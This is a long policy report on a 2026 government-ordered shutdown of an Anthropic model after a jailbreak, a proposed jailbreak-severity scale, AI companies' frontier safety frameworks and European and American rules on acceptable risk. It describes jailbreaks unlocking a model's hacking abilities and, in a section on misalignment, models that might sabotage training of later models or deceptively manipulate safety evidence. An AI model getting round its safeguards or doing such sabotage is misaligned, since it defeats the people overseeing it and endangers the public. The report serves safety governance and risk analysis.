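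Stamos also led *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process. When SC Media counted, 126 people had signed, including heads of security at large companies. The signers called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

Other security specialists criticized that phrase. Davi Ottenheimer, who opposed the government's order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, a co-founder of an AI security start-up, thought the letter contradicted itself. He added that most defenders could not use Mythos's full abilities, because Anthropic reserved them for Glasswing members. Both objections weaken the letter's claims about the models in general, but neither man disputed the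 comparison with weaker models on the tasks in Amazon's report.

Officials described a much larger breach, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Sacks considered any bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon serious. He also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, after years of presenting itself as the cautious company. According to The Decoder, Amodei had warned in 2023 that one day "a jailbreak could be life or death".

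Amazon's public statements do not resolve the matter. A spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it keeps the details private. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, published on the eve of Fable 5's return, Amy Herzog, the head of security at Amazon's cloud business, wrote that the guardrails' most important purpose is to keep adversaries from doing deep vulnerability research. She added that the repaired model gives them no significant new abilities, but did not say how dangerous her colleagues' original finding had been.

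### What to compare the jailbreak with

Anthropic argued from marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to what is already available. Weaker models could produce everything the jailbreak had produced, so by this measure the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing. The government used a different baseline. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos set. On that view, a breach in Fable 5's safeguards is alarming even if the first output it allows is harmless, because the same safeguards block access to Mythos's capabilities.

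Suppose a pharmacy keeps aspirin on the lower shelf of a locked cabinet and morphine on the upper one. A customer reaches past the door and takes some aspirin. The pharmacist says that any supermarket sells aspirin, while the inspector says that the door is there to protect the morphine. Finding out whether the customer could have reached the morphine would be more useful than continuing to argue.

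The test on weaker models covered only what Amazon's researchers had extracted. To learn what else they could have extracted, someone would have to use the same technique on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, which contradicts what officials told Fox Business. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but gave no results. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic, though the company produced much of it and had a valuable product offline at the time.

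The government may also have been weighing the chance that particular people would misuse the models. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the administration had approved 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had Chinese ties. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

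A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. If suspicions about Chinese access did help to prompt the order, Anthropic spent 12 June arguing about the severity of one finding while officials were partly worried about who might exploit it, a concern that tests on weaker models could not have addressed.

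### Who should decide

In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that this order met none of those conditions, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied it to every developer. The administration official who spoke to Axios wanted any model at or above Mythos's level to go through the administration before release. Another person called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

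The Commerce Department issued the order under a power made for narrower purposes, which lets it privately inform a company that a particular export needs a licence. It has used this power fairly often for shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented and notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the powers behind it for AI systems that anyone can use online.

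Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. They also asked what criteria would allow the models to return and who in the administration would decide. Other developers needed the same answers to judge whether their own models could face similar restrictions.

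Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that some restrictions on exporting AI models might be justified, but only under clear rules and consistent standards. He also questioned the motive, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. The administration and Anthropic had fallen out earlier in the year over military uses of Anthropic's models, and the government had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order.

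The government and Anthropic also disagreed about what should happen while the risk was still in dispute. The government wanted Fable 5 offline until Anthropic had fixed it, and Anthropic wanted it online until someone showed serious harm. If the officials' description of the jailbreak was correct, leaving the model online would have given attackers a powerful tool for two weeks or more. If Anthropic's was correct, customers and defenders lost their best model for nearly three weeks over something that older models could do. The two sides could have agreed on every technical fact and still chosen differently, because they disagreed about which of these mistakes was more acceptable.

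### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a common way to grade jailbreaks and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It scores each finding on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
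| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many different targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
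| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

The first two axes describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm outside the laboratory. The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is.

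A scorer can raise the computed level, but nobody can lower it. Reasons to raise it include that the jailbreak has revealed a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, that no repair will be ready soon, or that it becomes worse in combination with other open findings. This rule stops a developer from explaining away a high level after computing it, but a developer who wants a low level can still give low scores on the axes.

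Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that month would have rated as severe if it had let someone use a model to discover the flaw when no other tool could. A jailbreak that led a model to find the same flaw today would rate CJS-0, with zero capability gain, because the flaw is well known and every scanner now detects it.

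A lower score for capability gain does not show whether the danger has fallen. Defenders may have learned to find and patch a flaw, as they did with Log4Shell, which reduces the danger. Or attackers may have got equally good tools from another source, in which case the jailbreak adds less but the public is no safer.

If Anthropic's tests on weaker models were sound, Amazon's finding would have shown no capability gain and would rate CJS-0. The scale therefore uses the same baseline that Anthropic defended in June. An official worried about the abilities that the safeguards blocked would have to show that the technique could unlock them. That is a reasonable requirement, and it would have given both sides a specific experiment to run instead of an argument over the word "serious".

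### Who scores, and when to shut a model down

Anthropic proposes to use the scale in its draft to decide its own responses, and the draft does not appoint an independent scorer. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. The draft sets no level at which a developer should withdraw a model or a government may order it to, so two parties could agree that a jailbreak was CJS-3 and still disagree about whether to shut the model down.

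*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, proposes that two government agencies, CAISI and the NSA, receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on models from across the industry and judge their severity. Testing every developer's model in the same way would have answered one of the questions that the members of Congress put to Lutnick. The proposal would not remove every conflict of interest, since in June the government was in a lawsuit with the company whose model it was judging.

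CNAS also proposes four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three of them roughly match Anthropic's measures of breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, has no axis of its own in Anthropic's draft. It records whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended work. Depth matters because an agent that stays jailbroken through a long task could carry out many steps of an attack itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days, according to Anthropic documentation that CNAS cites.

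CNAS lists responses of increasing strength. The weakest is fixing the single jailbreak. Stronger ones include correcting the safeguards more broadly and admitting only users with verified identities, and the strongest is cutting off public access. CNAS recommends matching the response to the severity but, like Anthropic, does not specify what level of severity justifies each response.

Amazon welcomed Anthropic's proposal but did not commit to it. Herzog called it a "first structure" for grading and responding to such problems and expected the industry to refine it. Other developers still had to negotiate with the government. In early July OpenAI was holding back its next model, GPT-5.6, and discussing the release with officials every day. People familiar with the matter told Axios that a clear approval process, with standards and timelines, still had to be worked out.

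## How AI companies set their own limits

The US government had published no limit on risk when it forced Claude Fable 5 offline, but Anthropic and its main rivals had written their own rules for deciding which risks to accept. Companies usually call these rules frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models. In them, a company describes which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

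AI companies can change the rules they set for themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all published new frameworks or new versions of existing ones between February and July 2026. Some changes made the rules stricter, while others removed a fixed consequence or a published number.

### The five frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models from its Google DeepMind laboratory, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April. The framework of xAI (2026), which makes Grok, took effect on 30 June. OpenAI has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets new legal requirements. When OpenAI (2026) published it, the company said that the older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains the foundation of its approach.

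| Company | Harm it counts as severe | What triggers action | What the company does then | Can a rival's release loosen the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Threats to human existence or to global systems; no figure | A capability, or heavy reliance on a model with wide access | Keeps its planned safeguards and publishes its reasons for going ahead | Yes, its promises to delay depend on what competitors do |
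| Google | "Severe" harm, with a lower "significant" level; no figures | A capability, with earlier alerts | Adds safeguards and releases the model if an internal body accepts the remaining risk | Yes, for misuse of a model and for protection against theft |
| OpenAI | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | A capability tier | Releases the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable | Yes, under the *Preparedness Framework* |
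| Meta | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm; no figure | A substantial contribution to a threat scenario, judged partly by test scores | Reduces the risk to "moderate or lower" before release | No explicit rule |
| xAI | "Significant or severe" harm; no figure | Acceptance criteria that it does not publish | Goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable, and may restrict users or features | No explicit rule |

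The companies define catastrophe very differently. An attack that killed 60 people would count as severe under OpenAI's governance framework, which uses the figures in a California law, but would be far too small to count under Anthropic's policy. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has in mind events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Meta's framework includes only harms that general-purpose AI makes newly possible and that are either immediate or irreparable. Meta handles gradual harms outside that framework.

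Meta publishes the most detailed test scores. Its first test of hacking ability gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple puzzles. A model that solves fewer than 75% of them in every category gets the lowest risk rating. If all the puzzles were equally hard, a model could reach 75% by succeeding in only about 13% of single attempts, because it would then fail all ten attempts on about a quarter of the puzzles. A model that reaches 75% in any category counts as high-risk, and Meta will not deploy it as planned until it has finished harder tests. In one of these, the model must carry out a realistic attack on a company-sized network without setting off any alarms.

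Meta also gives example scores for safeguards. On one test of dangerous biological questions, a high-risk model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use known tricks to get round its safeguards. Meta may require higher scores from some models.

xAI has moved in the other direction. Six months before its current framework, xAI (2025) said it would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model also had to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The honesty limit was lax, but an outsider could compare a model's score with it. Neither number appears in the June framework. xAI now writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and adds safety margins. The same sentence appears word for word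 in OpenAI's governance framework, published a month earlier. OpenAI goes on to describe its tiers, whereas xAI does not.

Meta loosened its limits in a different way, according to its change log. In April 2026, it changed the prescribed response to a "critical" model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to a "high" one from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta also made the ratings easier to reach. A model now has to contribute substantially to a threat scenario, whereas previously it had to be uniquely able to bring one about. More models will qualify as dangerous, but Meta can release a model with any rating if it concludes that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the remaining risk from Meta's Muse Spark model was acceptable under the new framework.

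These thresholds can still change what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model, and found that it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including during training. OpenAI took these steps before it knew whether Astra had crossed the threshold.

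### Why a capability threshold is not a risk limit

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. This threshold describes what the model can do, but the risk also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how many get past the safeguards, and how much damage they do.

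Suppose two companies have models that are equally good at hacking, and both models cross the same capability threshold. One company gives only 200 vetted security engineers access to its model, and the other lets anyone download its model. The downloadable model is far more likely to help a criminal.

Risks can also arise below a threshold. Google accepts a model that reaches none of its capability levels, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. That reasoning works for a single attacker, but if a million people use a model that gives each would-be attacker only slight help, the number of successful attacks may still rise.

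Companies have good reason to use thresholds because they can test a model's abilities before release, but there is no long record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to calculate a probability. To judge the risk those abilities pose, a company also needs an argument about who will use the model and how well its safeguards will work. Google requires such an argument, called a safety case, when a model reaches one of Google's critical levels. An internal body then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google admits that these assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and says it weighs safety against innovation.

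Outside analysts have criticised this reliance on judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new version's lower thresholds and stronger security but finds that Google still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's 2025 text was not much of a commitment because it generally did not state how sure the company had to be that its safeguards would work.

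Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all used safety margins, but none of them publishes a maximum probability of severe harm, so an outsider cannot tell how far below an acceptable level of risk any of them stays. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, in case a model reaches one before its next full assessment. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, which allows for error in measuring ability. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer in its testing, but replaced it in 2024 with informal estimates because it thought the science too immature to justify a precise figure.

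### Four baselines for marginal risk

When companies assess marginal risk, they use at least four different baselines.

Human performance is the simplest point of comparison. In its 2025 framework, xAI reported that its models were worse at hacking than a human professional, so it relied on its ordinary refusal policy to prevent cyberattacks. Meta also compares its models with human experts. This comparison can understate the risk, because a model that is worse than a professional may still be much better than the amateur using it, and may be cheap enough to run a thousand times at once.

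Another baseline is the world before a certain kind of AI existed. Google compares misuse risks with a world without generative AI. OpenAI, when judging whether a model helps novices make biological or chemical weapons, compares it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 for its threshold on new weapons. These baselines don't rise as models improve, so they are useful for tracking change over several years. But they are not interchangeable, because help that an attacker could get from a chatbot in 2023 counts as added risk on OpenAI's baseline but not on Anthropic's.

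Companies use their own earlier models mainly to decide whether a new one needs a fresh assessment. Google repeats its full assessment if a new version has gained abilities that could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. It compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, which may be older than the last one it released. Comparing only with the last release could miss gains that build up in small steps. If ten releases in a row are each 5% more capable than the one before, the tenth is 63% more capable than the model Google assessed before them.

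Rivals' models are the most disputed baseline. Anthropic used this baseline in June when it argued that weaker models could do everything Amazon's jailbreak had made Fable 5 do. Google may count it in favour of a release if another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported in 2025 that OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

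Some companies measure the same model's risk against two baselines. At Google, a model can reach a critical level if it makes severe harm more likely than it would be without generative AI. But Google may also consider rivals' models when deciding whether to release it, so it could release a model that has reached a critical level partly because of what rivals have released. Meta includes only harms that people could not cause without general-purpose AI, but when it runs experiments on how much a model helps people, the comparison group may use existing AI models.

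### One limit, two verdicts

The choice of baseline can decide whether a company has kept to its limit. In an invented example, criminals attempt 20 attacks a year on public water supplies. Without AI, 0.1% of attempts succeed, so the expected number of successes is 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. A new model raises the success rate to 0.3%, which raises the expected number to 0.06 a year, or about one every 17 years.

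The company has promised to keep the risk below 0.05 successful attacks a year. The total risk is 0.06, of which the model adds 0.04, so the company has broken its promise if the limit applies to total risk but kept it if the limit applies only to added risk. A company and a regulator could both sign such a limit and discover only after the model was on sale that they had interpreted it differently.

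A company can also use a limit on total risk to work out how strong its safeguards must be. An attacker who is kept from using the model still has the old 0.1% chance of success. If the safeguards keep 5 of the 20 attackers from using it, the expected number of successes is 15 × 0.003 + 5 × 0.001 = 0.05, exactly the limit. To leave a safety margin, the company would have to block more than five, whereas under the limit on added risk it would not have to block anyone.

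The company can't do either calculation from the model's ability alone. If the model also attracted new criminals and the number of attempts tripled to 60, the expected number of successes would be 0.18 a year. The company would then break both versions of the limit, even though the model would be no more capable.

There are reasonable arguments for both versions. The company did not create the original risk of 0.02, and if the risk without AI had already been 0.06, even a harmless model would have failed a limit on total risk. But the people who drink the water are exposed to the total risk, and it makes no difference to them how much of it came from AI.

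### How total risk grows when the baseline moves

A limit on added risk works much less well if the baseline moves with each release. Suppose the company releases a better model every year, each adding 0.04 expected attacks, and compares each one with a world that already has its previous model.

| Release | Baseline | Total after release | Added risk | Within the 0.05 limit on added risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
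| 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.04 | Yes |

Every release passes, but after the fifth the total risk is eleven times what it was without AI. A successful attack can be expected every four and a half years instead of every 50. If the company had measured each release against a world without AI, the second would have failed, because the added risk had by then reached 0.08.

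The same thing can happen between companies. Suppose two firms release equally capable models on the same day, and either model alone would raise the expected number of attacks from 0.02 to 0.06. Each firm can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would achieve nothing, because criminals would switch to the other. The extra 0.04 would disappear only if both firms withdrew their models, and neither firm regards it as its own.

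Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months assessing the absolute risk that remains from each threat, and it promises to admit when that risk is significant, even if competitors' models are equally dangerous. If a comparison with other companies is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the report. These rules would make a rise in total risk easier to see, but they set no maximum.

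Anthropic also had to choose a baseline for its own research. One of its thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up the development of better AI. A model crosses it if, among other conditions, progress is twice as fast as before AI contributed significantly. Anthropic measures progress by multiplying growth in computing power by gains in efficiency. If each normally triples in a year, progress is ninefold. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or 81-fold.

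In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. For example, if progress would have fallen to threefold a year but AI tools kept it at ninefold, AI would have doubled the rate on a logarithmic scale. The threshold still would not be crossed, because progress was no faster than in earlier years. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and in this case the trend might simply continue.

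### What the frameworks commit companies to

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. For each company and criterion, the researchers published a score, their reasons and suggestions for improvement.

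Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would have earned 75% and the median was 20%. In risk analysis, the best practices would have earned only 39%, compared with a median of 17%, which suggests that the whole industry has more to work out there.

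Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. They also warned that standards could weaken across the industry if companies judge their risk relative to competitors.

The researchers scored whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. Their criteria follow a framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had developed with others, so a company with a different approach to risk would tend to score badly. The study also predates the 2026 versions. Meta has since added test scores and named the executives responsible for its decisions, while xAI has removed its numbers.

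However, no company in the table states what probability of severe harm it would accept, and this remains the main gap. OpenAI specifies only the severity, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Several researchers and organisations have proposed acceptable probabilities, but none of these companies has adopted one in its framework.

Anthropic defends a less prescriptive approach. Its earlier policies listed the controls it would need at each level of capability, and it found such lists too rigid for future models. It now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is low, in whatever way suits the model. Anthropic acknowledges that an argument one company considers strong may look poor to another. It would like third parties to decide which arguments are good enough.

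### Arguing that misalignment risk is low

One argument of this kind concerns misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend. Anthropic worries most about models it relies on heavily in its own work, because they might tamper with the training of later models or the evidence about their safety.

A developer can argue that the risk from misalignment is low because the model is not capable of serious sabotage, because monitoring and restrictions would stop an attempt, or because training has given the model no inclination to try. In its policy, Anthropic expects to rely mostly on the models' limited ability at first. As models improve, it expects to need more evidence from monitoring and from the models' behaviour.

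A developer may argue that a model is safe even if its safeguards fail, because the model lacks the ability to cause harm. The developer cannot reuse that conclusion for more capable models, which may have that ability.

The evidence used in risk assessments may also become less reliable. Anthropic warns that advanced models might do much of the research behind an assessment and be skilled at deception. Analysts would then have to consider whether the models had manipulated much of the key evidence.

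Anthropic can remove confidential or dangerous details from the public version of a risk report, so people who read only that version may be unable to check its argument. Outside reviewers would see nearly everything, but the policy requires their review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

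### Whether to keep building

Better evidence about risk would not settle what a company should do when the risk is too high and its rivals carry on. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

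On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't.

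Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

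Neither promise covers a close race in which even one competitor has poor safeguards. Anthropic cited this situation as its reason for changing the policy. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it could decide not to.

Anthropic's case for going ahead in such a race also depends on its baseline for comparing its models with others, which treats the risk from rival systems as unavoidable. That is reasonable if competitors would release the same models on the same dates whatever Anthropic did. But if they are hurrying to keep up with Anthropic, its own pace causes part of the risk from their models.

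In the water example, suppose a rival is going to release a model that adds 0.04 expected attacks a year. If Anthropic releases an equally capable model on the same day, it adds nothing to that figure. But if news of Anthropic's plans leads the rival to release six months early, the public faces the extra risk for another half-year, adding 0.02 expected attacks. A comparison that takes the rival's release date as given would leave out that increase.

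Estimating that effect would require knowing what competitors would have done otherwise, which Anthropic can't observe. It can tell whether they have comparable safeguards only if they publish enough evidence. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would work best if third parties oversaw all the leading developers and judged their safety arguments. A company that delayed a model to make it safer would then have less reason to fear that a careless rival would overtake it.

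## What European and American law requires

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States sets a maximum probability of serious harm. The European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice require companies to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish how they judge it. A voluntary accord between six companies and the White House also provides for outside auditors.

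| Text | Who chooses the acceptable level | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Nobody named; in practice, first the company that makes the system | Reduce risk until it is "judged to be acceptable" | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The company, in advance | Go ahead only if the model meets the company's own criteria | August 2025, with enforcement of the underlying law from August 2026 |
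| California, SB 53 | The company | Publish a safety framework and follow it | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The company | Publish a safety framework and report incidents faster | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The company | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Nobody yet | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor | December 2026 |

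The AI Act bans a few practices outright, such as scoring people unfairly in ways that threaten their rights, and leaves room for judgement on everything else.

### Who judges under Article 9

The Act's strictest requirements for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, which include employment, education and the justice system. The provider, meaning the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, must manage the system's risks throughout its life. The current text of *Article 9*, published by the European Commission, requires measures that bring the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable".

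The EU AI Act does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. The provider has to judge first because it runs the risk management system. For most of the listed high-risk uses, it also certifies its own compliance without an outside body. National authorities can later inspect the system and disagree with the provider's judgment.

Article 9 also ranks the ways of reducing risk. The provider should first remove hazards through design "in as far as technically feasible", then add controls for what remains, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. This ranking helps a provider choose between measures but not decide when it has reduced risk enough.

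*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while lawmakers were still negotiating, called the Commission's original approach to acceptable risk unworkable. It recommended considering reasonableness, weighing costs against benefits, giving affected groups more say, and having regulators provide guidance. The final Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or information, but its test of acceptability mentions neither reasonableness nor cost. It therefore gives inspectors no equivalent of the test available to British safety inspectors, which is whether the cost of a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

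Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, but the Act does not set the thresholds. Suppose two companies sell agents that sort job applications. Before testing, one decides that its agent may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants, and the other allows 8%. Among 5,000 qualified applicants, the first threshold permits 100 wrongful rejections and the second permits 400. Each company can argue that its threshold suits the purpose, and an authority that considered 8% too high could not cite a figure in the Act to support its view.

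Providers must also judge a system's overall risk, so they might accept each hazard and still have to reject the total. If a system has 20 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 in 500. Combining risks this way works only for harms of a similar kind. Ziosi and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how to combine different kinds, such as discrimination and physical injury, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

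### The delay and the missing standard

Article 9 does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment to the Act, which the National Law Review calls the AI Omnibus, postponed them a week before the deadline. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

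When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it tied the new dates to the readiness of harmonised standards, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* European standards bodies write these technical documents, and authorities presume that a company following them complies with the matching part of the law. One draft standard, prEN 18228, covers AI risk management.

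Even a finished AI standard may not set a limit on acceptable risk. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires each manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the level. A similar AI standard would make companies' reasoning easier to compare but let each company set its own limits.

### The Code of Practice

Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest rules cover models that may pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to do so.

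The Code's safety rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, set out steps for deciding whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. For each risk, a company normally defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and why that method is sound. It then applies the tiers with a safety margin. Companies that sign the Code promise to "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable.

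The margin has to allow for three kinds of error. A model may become more capable after its assessment, testers may fail to draw out everything it can do, and someone may bypass its safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. If a company places a tier at 60 points on a hacking test and treats 55 as having reached it, the Code has no rule for deciding whether five points is enough. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave out the margin.

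CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sees the Code's main advantage as its timing. Companies choose their own level of acceptable risk, but they have to do it in advance, which makes it harder to loosen when a release is at stake. This protection is limited, because a company may still change its framework if it records what it changed and why. Several companies loosened theirs in 2026.

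In one place the Code also uses a baseline that shifts with the market. A company need not apply the Code's security measures against theft to a model less capable than one anybody can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. As downloadable models improve, more models will qualify for the exemption, including some that would have needed strict protection a year earlier.

The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance another way. Under the Code's terms, even adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

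### If the AI Office disagrees

Signatories must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, normally by the day a model goes on sale. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and give the safety margins used and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Companies may redact the Office's copy only where national security laws require it. CSET notes that they have to publish only summaries, and only in limited circumstances.

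The Office does not have to approve the model first. If it doubts the company's judgement, it can demand documents, and if those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 93* contains the strongest power. It allows the Commission to request further safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

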